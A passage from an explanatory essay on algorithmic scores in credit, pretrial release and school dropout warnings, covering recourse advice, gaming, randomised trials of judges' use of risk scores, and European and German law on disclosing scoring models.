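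Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined the assumptions behind such advice in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A change in a feature has to correspond to something the applicant can do, but "earn $25,000 more" doesn't name an action. An applicant might earn more by changing jobs, but she would then have a short time in her current job, which many lenders count against her. Dividing each change by how much people differ on that feature doesn't measure effort. Saving $5,000 may be easy for someone without children and impossible for someone who supports her parents.

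The advice also leaves out effects on the rest of a person's life. She might reach the savings target by cancelling her health insurance. It also rests on the assumptions that the lender will still use the same rule when she reapplies, that increasing a favorable feature never hurts her application, and that the lender decides only whether to approve the loan. In practice, the lender may approve it at an interest rate she can't afford.

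Lenders could avoid some of these mistakes by learning more about each applicant's life, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because advice meant to respect people's autonomy would then require more intrusion. They also point out that whoever chooses among several valid explanations has a good deal of power. A bank could tell the applicant to save $5,000 or to take out one of its own credit cards, and both explanations might be valid.

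### Advice that raises the chance of repayment

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021), the source of this lender example, showed that the advised change can also be larger than necessary. Suppose that people save 30 cents of every extra dollar they earn. A $10,000 raise then adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and she reaches $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. The ordinary method gave a required raise of $25,000 because it treated her savings as fixed while her salary rose. To give her the better advice, the lender has to know how the features affect one another, which a fitted weight doesn't show.

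Even correct advice of this kind guarantees only that the applicant gets the loan, not that she will repay it. She could borrow $5,000 from her brother, leave it in her account until the lender has checked, and then give it back. The method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) therefore recommends only actions that are likely enough to change the real outcome, here repayment. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether someone has Covid from vaccination and symptoms. The method wouldn't recommend suppressing a cough, because that would improve the prediction without making anyone less infectious. If the lender's causal knowledge is right and its model is good, applicants whose ability to repay really improves will usually be accepted too.

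The interests of lender and borrower can still diverge. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, by Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), points out that advice about the smallest sufficient change moves people to just above the cut-off, where predictions are least certain. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses a group with a 10% chance and is wrong about the one in ten who would have repaid. If its advice then raises everyone's chance to exactly 50% and it accepts them all, it is wrong about half, five times as many as before, even though everyone became a better borrower. If they had raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay, it would be wrong about nine in ten.

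Lenders also refit their models, and advice that many people follow can change what the new model learns. If thousands of applicants deposit a relative's money in their accounts, savings stop predicting repayment, the refitted model gives them less weight, and people who followed the advice are refused again. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) found in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that advice can fail in this way when it tells people to change features that don't cause the outcome, or when the advice itself depends on such features. They recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome.

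These results come from proofs and simulated applicants, and a simulation includes only the causes its author put in. Lenders rarely know the real causes. They could learn more by advising a random half of refused applicants, then lending to some people from both the advised and unadvised halves.

### Vaguer advice, causal advice and human review

An operator could make gaming harder by giving vaguer advice. A bank might tell the applicant to build up her savings without mentioning $5,000. She then couldn't aim exactly at the cut-off, but she also couldn't judge whether the effort is worthwhile. In Nairobi, people who knew only what kind of data a rule used often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Vagueness also doesn't fix bad advice. "Add images" is already vague, but it is the wrong advice for someone whose article on tax law has no sources.

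Restricting advice to causes addresses the underlying problem, and an operator can do it without rebuilding the score. The bank can keep using every feature that predicts repayment but recommend only changes that make repayment more likely. If the weights are public, however, people can see the other features and act on them anyway. Someone whose low score comes mostly from features that aren't causes will also get no advice, which is honest but not very helpful. Choosing features that people can change isn't enough either. In the Wikimedia model, the number of images is a problem partly because editors can change it so easily.

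Human review works best where the reviewer can see something the score leaves out. A loan officer can ask where last month's $5,000 came from, and an experienced editor can open a source and check whether it supports the sentence. But this takes time, and on Wikipedia the people who clean up after bad suggestions are volunteers. Review improves later suggestions only if somebody feeds the results back into the system. The Wikimedia Foundation's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* proposes that the Foundation's software stop offering links that editors have already removed, and learn from those removals.

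For a bank, causal advice combined with a check on sudden changes seems the best of these options. Wikipedia could offer suggestions tied to a specific claim, as the request for a source does, and use the overall score only for ranking and research. Both would still need a measure of success that the advice can't inflate. Ross's project is developing one for Wikipedia by paying experienced editors $21 for every five articles they assess in detail, including for mistakes typical of AI. If those assessments improve after editors follow a suggestion, the articles have probably improved too. That inference might no longer hold if the assessments were turned into a new automatic score and editors were advised on how to raise it.

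## Recommendations to officials: pretrial release and school dropout scores

When a bank tells a refused borrower to save $5,000, she decides whether to do it. Other scores are meant to help an official make decisions about someone else, like the ranked lists given to French benefit inspectors. In much of the United States, judges see such a score before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. Schools in Wisconsin received a score for every middle-school pupil, showing who might drop out. Researchers have studied how officials used the scores in both cases and whether using them helped.

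### Nine facts and three scores

The judges' score is the Public Safety Assessment. Its developers fitted it to about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. (This organisation, APPR for short, helps courts to use it.) The assessment predicts whether a released person will miss a court hearing, whether police will arrest them for a new offence, and whether they will arrest them for a new violent one. It has nine features, all with fixed points, which the Laura & John Arnold Foundation publishes:

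| Feature | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour (minor) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony (serious) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
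| Missed hearings, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| **Most points possible** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6. The third becomes a "violence flag" if it reaches four.

A hypothetical 20-year-old has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he didn't go to jail, no pending charges and no missed hearings. He takes a jacket from a shop and pushes past a guard at the door, and the police book him for theft. He gets one point on the scale for missed hearings, which converts to a score of 2, and three points on the scale for new arrests, which convert to a score of 3. He also gets one point on the violence scale, too few for a flag.

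### Who can change the score

The young man can do almost nothing about these numbers, because they come from his age and from court and police records, and he is already in jail when they are added up. He can keep his future scores low by attending hearings, but that is improvement rather than gaming, since attendance is one of the things the score is meant to predict. The table does create an odd incentive to plead guilty. A pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest total and a first misdemeanour conviction adds only one, so a person who pleads guilty to a pending misdemeanour and avoids jail will score lower at the next arrest. Probably few people would plead guilty for that reason.

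The police can change much more. In San Francisco, where courts tried out the assessment in 2016 and 2017, local rules turned the scores into one of four recommendations. The young man's scores of 2 and 3 would lead to the mildest, release with reminders of court dates. If the officer books him for robbery instead of theft, because of the push, those two scores stay the same, since neither depends on the current charge. But his violence points rise from one to four, so he gets the flag. Robbery was also on a list of charges that automatically led to the strictest recommendation, "Release Not Recommended".

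Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how often charges that never led to a conviction had this kind of effect. They had 1,916 assessments of people whom the city's public defender represented. They wrote a program that followed the public rules, and its final recommendations matched the original forms in 97.4% of cases. Then they ran it again using only the charges on which the person was eventually convicted. For the cases in which every charge had been settled, the results were:

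| | With the booking charges | With proven charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised by one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

The unproven charges made the final recommendation stricter in 27% of cases, entirely through the violence flag and the city's own rules about charges.

The 27% figure may overstate how often the police exaggerated charges, because some people committed the offence but the evidence fell short, and others pleaded guilty in a different case, which the researchers counted as no conviction in this one. The figure could also be too low, because plea bargaining often starts from the booking charge, so an inflated charge can lead to an inflated conviction. Boudin worked for the public defender's office, which had an interest in the result, but the method is easy to check because the rules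 are public.

Unproven charges led to an automatic "Release Not Recommended" for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others. But these charges made the final recommendation stricter about equally often in both groups, because more of the Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level. Lum and colleagues warn that if a city softened its rules, it might expose a racial gap that the old rules had hidden.

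Lum and colleagues found no evidence that officers chose charges to influence the score, but they point out that an officer could. Booking charges get almost no oversight, and the assessment comes out within 24 hours, before the district attorney has reviewed them. An officer who wanted to keep someone in jail would need only the list of serious charges, not the points table. Keeping the weights secret would therefore do little to prevent this gaming, and it would have made the study much harder. Lum and colleagues suggest comparing how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, which a city could do with its own booking records.

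### From a score to conditions of release

San Francisco's recommendations mixed prediction with policy. APPR's research summary *The Public Safety Assessment* reports that, in the data behind the assessment, between 4% and 11% of people with a violence flag were arrested for a violent offence while they were free, compared with 1% to 3% of those without one. At least 89% of people with the flag were not arrested for violence. Whether a risk of that size justifies keeping someone in jail is a legal and moral question that officials cannot answer from data about past cases.

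That is the main reason for keeping the advice in a separate document, the Release Conditions Matrix. Its grid has the two six-point scores along its sides, and each box gives a level of release. A second table lists what each level involves, such as a monthly call to court staff. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to fill in the grid together. They know what their state's law allows and how many people their staff can supervise, but at first they don't know how people with a given score behave locally. In the places that supplied the original data, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of about 90%, but a county has to collect its own figures and then adjust its grid.

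The matrix doesn't include detention. A judge can detain someone only on grounds set by law and after a hearing, so the matrix applies once the judge has decided on release. APPR also avoids the word "recommendations" and calls the conditions "presumptive", meaning they are a starting point for a typical person with those scores.

Courts that adopted the assessment before 2018 often used an older Decision Making Framework, which could recommend detention or money bail and often raised the recommended level automatically for certain charges. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* asks them to stop all of these practices. It argues that automatic increases can undermine the research behind the score, and that a pretrial decision should depend on the individual case, not on the charge alone. Lum and colleagues warn that a judge may mistake a stricter level for a sign of higher measured risk when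 it only reflects a policy about charges. APPR also advises against colouring any box orange or red, since most people with high scores still come back to court and stay out of trouble.

Under APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment*, courts also may not alter the points and must show the result for each feature on every report, which lets a defence lawyer spot a wrong entry. Staff must calculate the scores by computer to avoid mistakes, although anyone with the table can check the sum by hand.

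Even after the changes, a county can still add guidance to the matrix guide that a judge should consider a higher level for serious violent charges, whatever the scores. A robbery charge would no longer automatically put the young man in the strictest category, but the judge would still see the charge and the flag, both of which depend on what the officer wrote down.

### What judges did with the advice

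The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money for release, and cash bail. The commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores and a recommendation from the older framework in only a random half of hearings.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the commissioners moved modestly towards the advice. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the decisions were:

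| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Advice not shown | 58% | 19% | 23% |

The advice made little difference to other outcomes. Police arrested 28% of people for a new offence where the commissioner had seen the advice, and 27% where the commissioner hadn't. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and racial gaps were also about the same in both halves. The assessment did no measurable harm, but it brought none of the improvements the county had hoped for.

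Danser and colleagues have two tentative explanations. One is that the scores didn't separate people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missed hearings missed them only slightly more often than those with low scores. Results elsewhere are also modest, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.68 in APPR's summary. The lowest, for missed hearings in Harris County, Texas, is not much better than chance. The other is that bail itself hardly affects what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under low cash bail.

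Did the advice at least make individual decisions more accurate? That is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around part of the problem. Because the hearings were divided at random, both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of them get one when the commissioner sees the advice, the missing ones must have got cash bail they didn't need:

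needless bail with advice − needless bail without advice = correct releases without advice − correct releases with advice

For example, if 600 well-behaved people in every 1,000 got signature bonds without the advice and 570 did with it, the advice caused 30 needless bail decisions. The researchers don't need to know how many such decisions there were in total.

They applied this to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, about 40% of its cases. When the decision-maker hadn't seen the recommendation, their decision differed from it 30% of the time, usually because it was more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but had no clear effect on accuracy. Following it in every case would have led to more needless bail, especially for people who weren't white. The researchers also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a now-old language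 model, and its decisions were too harsh in the same way.

Which approach is better also depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. For violent offences, human decisions were better even if needless bail counts only about a third as much as releasing someone who then commits violence. For missed hearings, human decisions were clearly better only if needless bail counts at least 1.6 times as much as a missed hearing.

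These results are about the recommendation, which combined the scores with the county's own rules. More lenient rules would have produced less needless bail from the same scores, so the harshness may be due more to the rules than to the points. The decision-makers also had information that the scores lack. They always read a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). This makes it hard to tell whether someone who departed from the advice had a good reason. It should be easier in a sister trial in four Utah counties. Judges there decide from files on a computer, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

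### A recommendation without a new prediction

Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. In 2011 its courts used their own points system, not the Public Safety Assessment. Court staff told judges over the phone whether a person's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the calculation of risk stayed the same.

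Judges could already ask for the risk level, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they only wanted information from a score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, before and after the law. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in the cases with a recommendation. Some of that increase may have come from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone for people near the cut-off.

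She also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had none of the risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that their risk was low, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too. Her explanation is that judges can blame the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime, which makes leniency less dangerous for their careers. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards.

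The cut-off was a political choice. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 32% of cases, but the recommendation covered 90%. To match judges' existing practice, the state would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. An audit of the points alone would therefore miss the part of the system that changed judges' behaviour most. A court that publishes its weights should also publish its cut-offs and its matrix.

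Judges could still ignore the recommendation if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. According to APPR's summary, releases without financial conditions rose 13% immediately after Kentucky's reform, but the increase then faded almost completely, possibly because judges overrode the results more often. The American Constitution Society (2018) likewise found little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and very large differences in how closely judges followed the advice. The limited effect on incarceration can be consistent with Albright's result if many people who got lenient decisions would have managed to pay bail anyway. Uneven use may also be unfair. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that judges follow such advice inconsistently for different types of defendants, and that racial gaps in pretrial release grew in Kentucky after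 the state introduced its tool.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race, to predict whether each pupil would finish high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Red is one of the two colours that APPR tells courts to avoid.

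Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with their later outcomes. About 97% of the pupils at low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, well above the figures for the Public Safety Assessment. The predicted probabilities underestimated pupils' chances of graduating but ranked pupils in roughly the right order.

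The ranking was less reliable when comparing pupils from different racial groups. Among pupils whose true chance of graduating was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A counsellor who started with the lowest predictions would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. The department had built the system partly to reduce racial gaps in graduation.

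Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a warning helped by comparing pupils just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils had almost identical predictions, so any jump in graduation at the line should come from the label and the school's response to it. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The comparison also doesn't measure the label's effect on pupils far below the line, who had the most to gain.

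One likely reason for the uncertain result is that the department didn't give schools a plan for helping pupils with a red label. It suggested that schools start with the high-risk pupils, but it gave no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils got, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). After eleven years, nobody could tell from its data whether tutoring worked better than counselling, or whether either worked.

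Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They fitted one model to all the features and another only to facts about schools and districts, such as size, average test scores and local income. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. The full model was more accurate, but both groups contained many pupils who needed help.

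Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If the help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, about 360 more will graduate whichever model picks the pupils, so the extra accuracy of the individual predictions doesn't increase the number of graduates.

This conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups. If the help instead removed an eighth of each pupil's risk of not graduating, it would produce about 350 extra graduates with the full model and 290 with the school-level one, because the pupils picked by the full model are at higher risk. But help could also work better for the pupils picked by the school-level model, who had better attendance and test scores and so may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Without records of what help schools gave, nobody can know which assumption is right.

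School-level targeting also needs much less personal data, and it can direct money to things that only a whole school can have, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable". Its main drawback is that it misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of pupils had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating under the individual model but fell outside the school-level high-risk group. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to places like New York City.

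### When a more accurate score would help

How much a score's accuracy matters depends on what the official can do with the score. According to APPR's guide, court-date reminders improve attendance by roughly 30% to 50%. Text messages are cheap enough for a court to send to everyone, so it doesn't need to know who is likely to forget.

Two studies in the guide found that supervision before trial improved court attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk, while for people at low risk it made no difference or made things worse. Staff time is also limited, so a score that separated these groups better would help a court supervise the people most likely to benefit and leave the others alone.

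Even a perfect prediction might achieve little when it is used to set bail. Suppose 270 of 1,000 arrested people would commit a new offence on a signature bond, and a score identifies exactly those 270. If the Dane County estimate is right and bail changes the behaviour of only 50 people in 1,000, demanding cash from all 270 would prevent at most 50 of them from offending. At least 220 would still offend after finding the money or waiting in jail until they could.

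A useful score would pick out the 50. It would have to predict how bail changes people's behavior, rather than how they behave without it, and records of past offending aren't enough for that on their own. The court would need to compare similar people who did and didn't have to pay bail, preferably assigned at random from among those for whom either decision would be lawful. Wisconsin's schools could have used the same method to learn who benefits from tutoring, by holding a lottery whenever more pupils needed tutoring than there were places.

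## Legal duties to disclose and forms of partial publication

The foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment chose to publish the assessment's points, and SCHUFA says it also acted voluntarily. Other operators refuse, and whether the law can compel them depends on who runs the score, what they use it for and who is asking. European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of their own results, which can be much less than an auditor needs. Few laws require operators to publish their weights to everyone.

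### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the bureau had rated her, it gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the bureau had done enough.

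CK appealed, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value, which would have given her the whole model. The expert also wanted her to see a sample of other scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the disclosed information was true.

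The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires less. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of how the operator actually used the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet the duty, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if facts about them had been different, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed for refused borrowers.

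An operator can therefore publish its entire code, as CNAF did, and still owe people an explanation. SCHUFA's points table comes much closer to what the judges want because anyone can add up the points.

A good explanation can also reveal weights. Suppose the library tells the borrower at 46% that she would have been at 37% with text reminders. She can convert both figures to odds and divide the second by the first, which gives an odds ratio of 0.69, close to the true value of 0.67. Similar explanations about late returns and new cards would give her the rest of the model. A model with hundreds of interacting features would be far harder to reconstruct this way.

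Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret. The Court held that an operator who makes this claim must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't fix the outcome in advance. Trade secrecy can still limit an explanation, and the judges didn't consider whether the risk of gaming could too.

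### When a credit score counts as a decision

In 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit bureau only calculates a number and the bank makes the decision. As Huertas explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies substantially on it. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

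Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both rulings on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who asked SCHUFA about his scores in 2023. SCHUFA sent him a table of everything it had sent to businesses about him over the previous year. Its estimates to one bank of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why.

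A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell a man more about his score. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that federal judges set that order aside and sent the case back, along with three others. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him. The federal judges held that he has a right to an explanation only if a business relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him. SCHUFA says it never sent his basic score to any business, and if that is true, it doesn't have to explain that score.

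A customer can hardly prove how a bank reached its decision, so the judges eased the burden of proof. He has to show that SCHUFA sent a business his score and that the business decided against him at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. At least six higher regional courts had required stricter proof.

If his claim gets that far, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, how it weighted them against each other, and why his scores differed so much. Its letter had only graded the types on a scale from "++" downwards. SCHUFA doesn't have to give him the formula, but it can't withhold the explanation simply by calling it a trade secret. But the judges found no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

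Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), calls the rulings a dangerous turn that people overlooked because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scores. A clear drawback of requiring harm is that someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a mortgage apparently has to wait until a bank turns her down.

### Germany's new scoring law

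Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. The text is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the April report in which a parliamentary committee recommended it. Anyone who asks must be able to learn from the operator:

- which of her data and which criteria it used
- how it weighted the criteria that influence the score most
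- how meaningful her particular score is
- which scores it calculated and who received them

The operator has to keep this information for a year. The duty to explain how meaningful a score is goes beyond what the federal judges found in the GDPR, but it may be hard to enforce. The judges had rejected the Dresden court's order partly because it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to the score's "meaningfulness". They found both expressions too vague, and Section 37a uses both. A statute can be more general than a court order, but people who sue under it will probably have to ask for something definite, such as the default rate among people with the same score.

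According to the committee's report, businesses said they generally handled such requests already and that only the one-year storage rule was new. The October ruling on SCHUFA's letter suggests their view was optimistic.

The section also bans operators from using age, sex, names, address data, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health. An auditor can check this from the list of features alone, but needs more than the list to find out whether a permitted feature is a proxy for a banned one. For example, the age of someone's oldest bank contract correlates with their own age. SCHUFA also gives up to 94 points for time at the current address, and it is unclear whether the ban on "address data" covers how long people have lived somewhere or only where they live.

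Six days after § 37a BDSG took effect, the German data protection authorities partly answered vzbv's question about which scores it covers. Their joint decision, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), holds that the section applies directly only to automated decisions. If a person really makes the decision, the authorities say the operator should still consider the section's lists of banned data and usable debts when it justifies the scoring. None of the four points in their joint decision extends the duty to explain to these cases in the same way.

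Operators can still base automated decisions on consent or on the needs of a contract. In the committee, the AfD predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of more data to get better terms. Borrowers who did so would keep the GDPR's right to an explanation but might lose the protection of the bans.

### Public bodies and other countries

French law goes further for public bodies. An agency that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must tell her so. If she asks, it must give her the data and parameters it applied to her case, with their weights where appropriate. Larger agencies must also publish the main rules of such algorithms online. But an agency may withhold documents if releasing them would make offences harder to detect or prevent.

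Of the laws discussed here, this exception comes closest to recognising gaming as a reason for secrecy. It is a poor fit for a score like CNAF's, because most of the errors that score finds are not offences someone was trying to hide. A court could still accept the exception for particular features, such as a threshold below which corrections go unnoticed, without letting the agency withhold the whole model.

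The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain important decisions, including many about credit and public benefits. It classes most such systems as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and a very simple points table may not count as AI.

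American lenders must give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. Under the official commentary on the federal rule, they don't have to explain how or why a reason counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But it can't leave out a main reason just because the link to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, so applicants at least learn about strange features that were main reasons for a refusal.

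A 2019 California law requires pretrial agencies to publish the features and weights of their risk scores, along with studies of how well the scores work. In Britain, government policy rather than statute requires central government departments to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. The exemptions largely follow those in freedom of information law. Entries cover a tool's purpose, data and oversight, but usually not its weights.

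### Publishing part of a model

Cofone and Strandburg propose that operators disclose in phases. Everyone who uses a score for important decisions would first publish its error rates, its results for different groups, and how representative the data behind those figures are. They would have to do this even if nobody had shown that anything was wrong. An operator whose figures looked bad would then have to justify them or release more information.

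European law gives individuals almost the reverse. The man who sued SCHUFA may get an explanation of the weighting, but the GDPR doesn't entitle him to know how reliable the model is. Section 37a requires both, but only for one person's score at a time. Neither the GDPR nor Section 37a requires a bureau to publish error rates by group.

There are several ways to disclose part of a model:

| Form | Who can audit | What a gamer learns | Where it has been used |
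|---|---|---|---|
| Features without weights | Anyone, for unlawful or irrelevant features | What to change, and often in which direction | American credit refusals, for the main reasons only |
| Superseded versions | Anyone, but only the old model | As much of the current rule as resembles the old one | CNAF's 2010 and 2014 models |
| Access under a confidentiality agreement | Those who sign, who may be unable to publish what they find | Nothing, unless someone who signed leaks it or games the score | SCHUFA's business customers, for its old scores |
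| Release to a regulator or court only | Officials and their experts | Little, apart from what individual explanations reveal | EU disputes over trade secrets |
| Error rates first, weights if these look bad | Anyone for accuracy; later, anyone for the formula | Nothing at first | First step only, in the Dutch childcare case |

If an operator publishes its features but not its weights, auditors may lose more than gamers do. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that a credit bureau could release its code with the weights removed, so that auditors can look for places where it might penalise a group unfairly. If CNAF did the same, auditors could see that its model uses child support, but not how it treats people who receive none. Someone who rents a stranger's credit history to raise their own score only needs to know that old accounts help, not how much.

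Superseded versions show how an agency treated people in the past, which matters to anyone seeking compensation. They are a poor guide to the present, as La Quadrature du Net's outdated list of CNAF's features showed. CNAF has also been able to choose which old versions it releases. A rule that each version becomes public when its successor takes over would prevent this. But people could then prepare for a score that is no longer in use, with the problems that Shao and colleagues describe.

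Confidential access works only if the right people get it. The businesses that could see SCHUFA's old algorithm had good reason to check whether it predicted defaults, but much less reason to check whether it treated young borrowers fairly. In Colombia, the government gave the poverty formula to local officials, who could gain votes by misusing it. Cofone and Strandburg also propose a "walled garden", where approved researchers can run certain tests on a model. This seems safer than sending out copies, although whoever approves the researchers and the tests could keep out critics.

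Cofone and Strandburg also suggest patenting parts of a model. A patent makes the invention public but stops competitors from using it, so it could address the objection about trade secrets. However, a borrower could still read the patent and game the score. They therefore propose that operators patent the parts that are hard to game.

Regulators and courts can see everything, but they need to know both statistics and the field where the score is used. CNAF's own working group mistook an odds ratio of 1 for a sign that a category carried no extra risk. Cofone and Strandburg add that a government agency is better placed to oversee companies than to oversee other parts of the government. They suggest that unions or campaign groups could examine a model on behalf of the people they represent, perhaps under a legal duty of loyalty to them.

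Courts are also slow. The Court of Justice ruled on CK's case more than five years after an Austrian court had decided that the bureau owed her an explanation. When a court weighs one person's rights against a trade secret, other people with the same score may learn nothing from the result.

### Does useful disclosure enable gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg claim that operators can ordinarily disclose useful information, such as the characteristics of their training data and "key system design parameters", without enabling gaming. How much this covers is unclear, because elsewhere they give features and weights as examples of design parameters but also accept that publishing every detail of a moderately accurate model can lead to serious gaming.

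The claim is convincing for error rates and results by group. Knowing that a score is wrong for 12% of single mothers doesn't help anyone change their own score. The same is true of knowing the sources of the training data, or the weights of features that people can't alter, except where the score decides whom to check and people can learn from those weights that they won't be checked.

The evidence is mixed on whether withholding details helps when people can easily alter the features. It clearly helped in Nairobi, where people who knew only the general kind of data often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But phone use is an unusual basis for a score, and few people can guess how evening texts affect it. Indonesian households could easily guess that a poverty score counts televisions, and they acted on that guess without seeing any weights.

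Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure helps people whom the score wrongly refuses. If a moderately accurate model wrongly accepts people as often as it wrongly refuses them, they see no general reason to expect disclosure to lead to more gaming than correction of errors.

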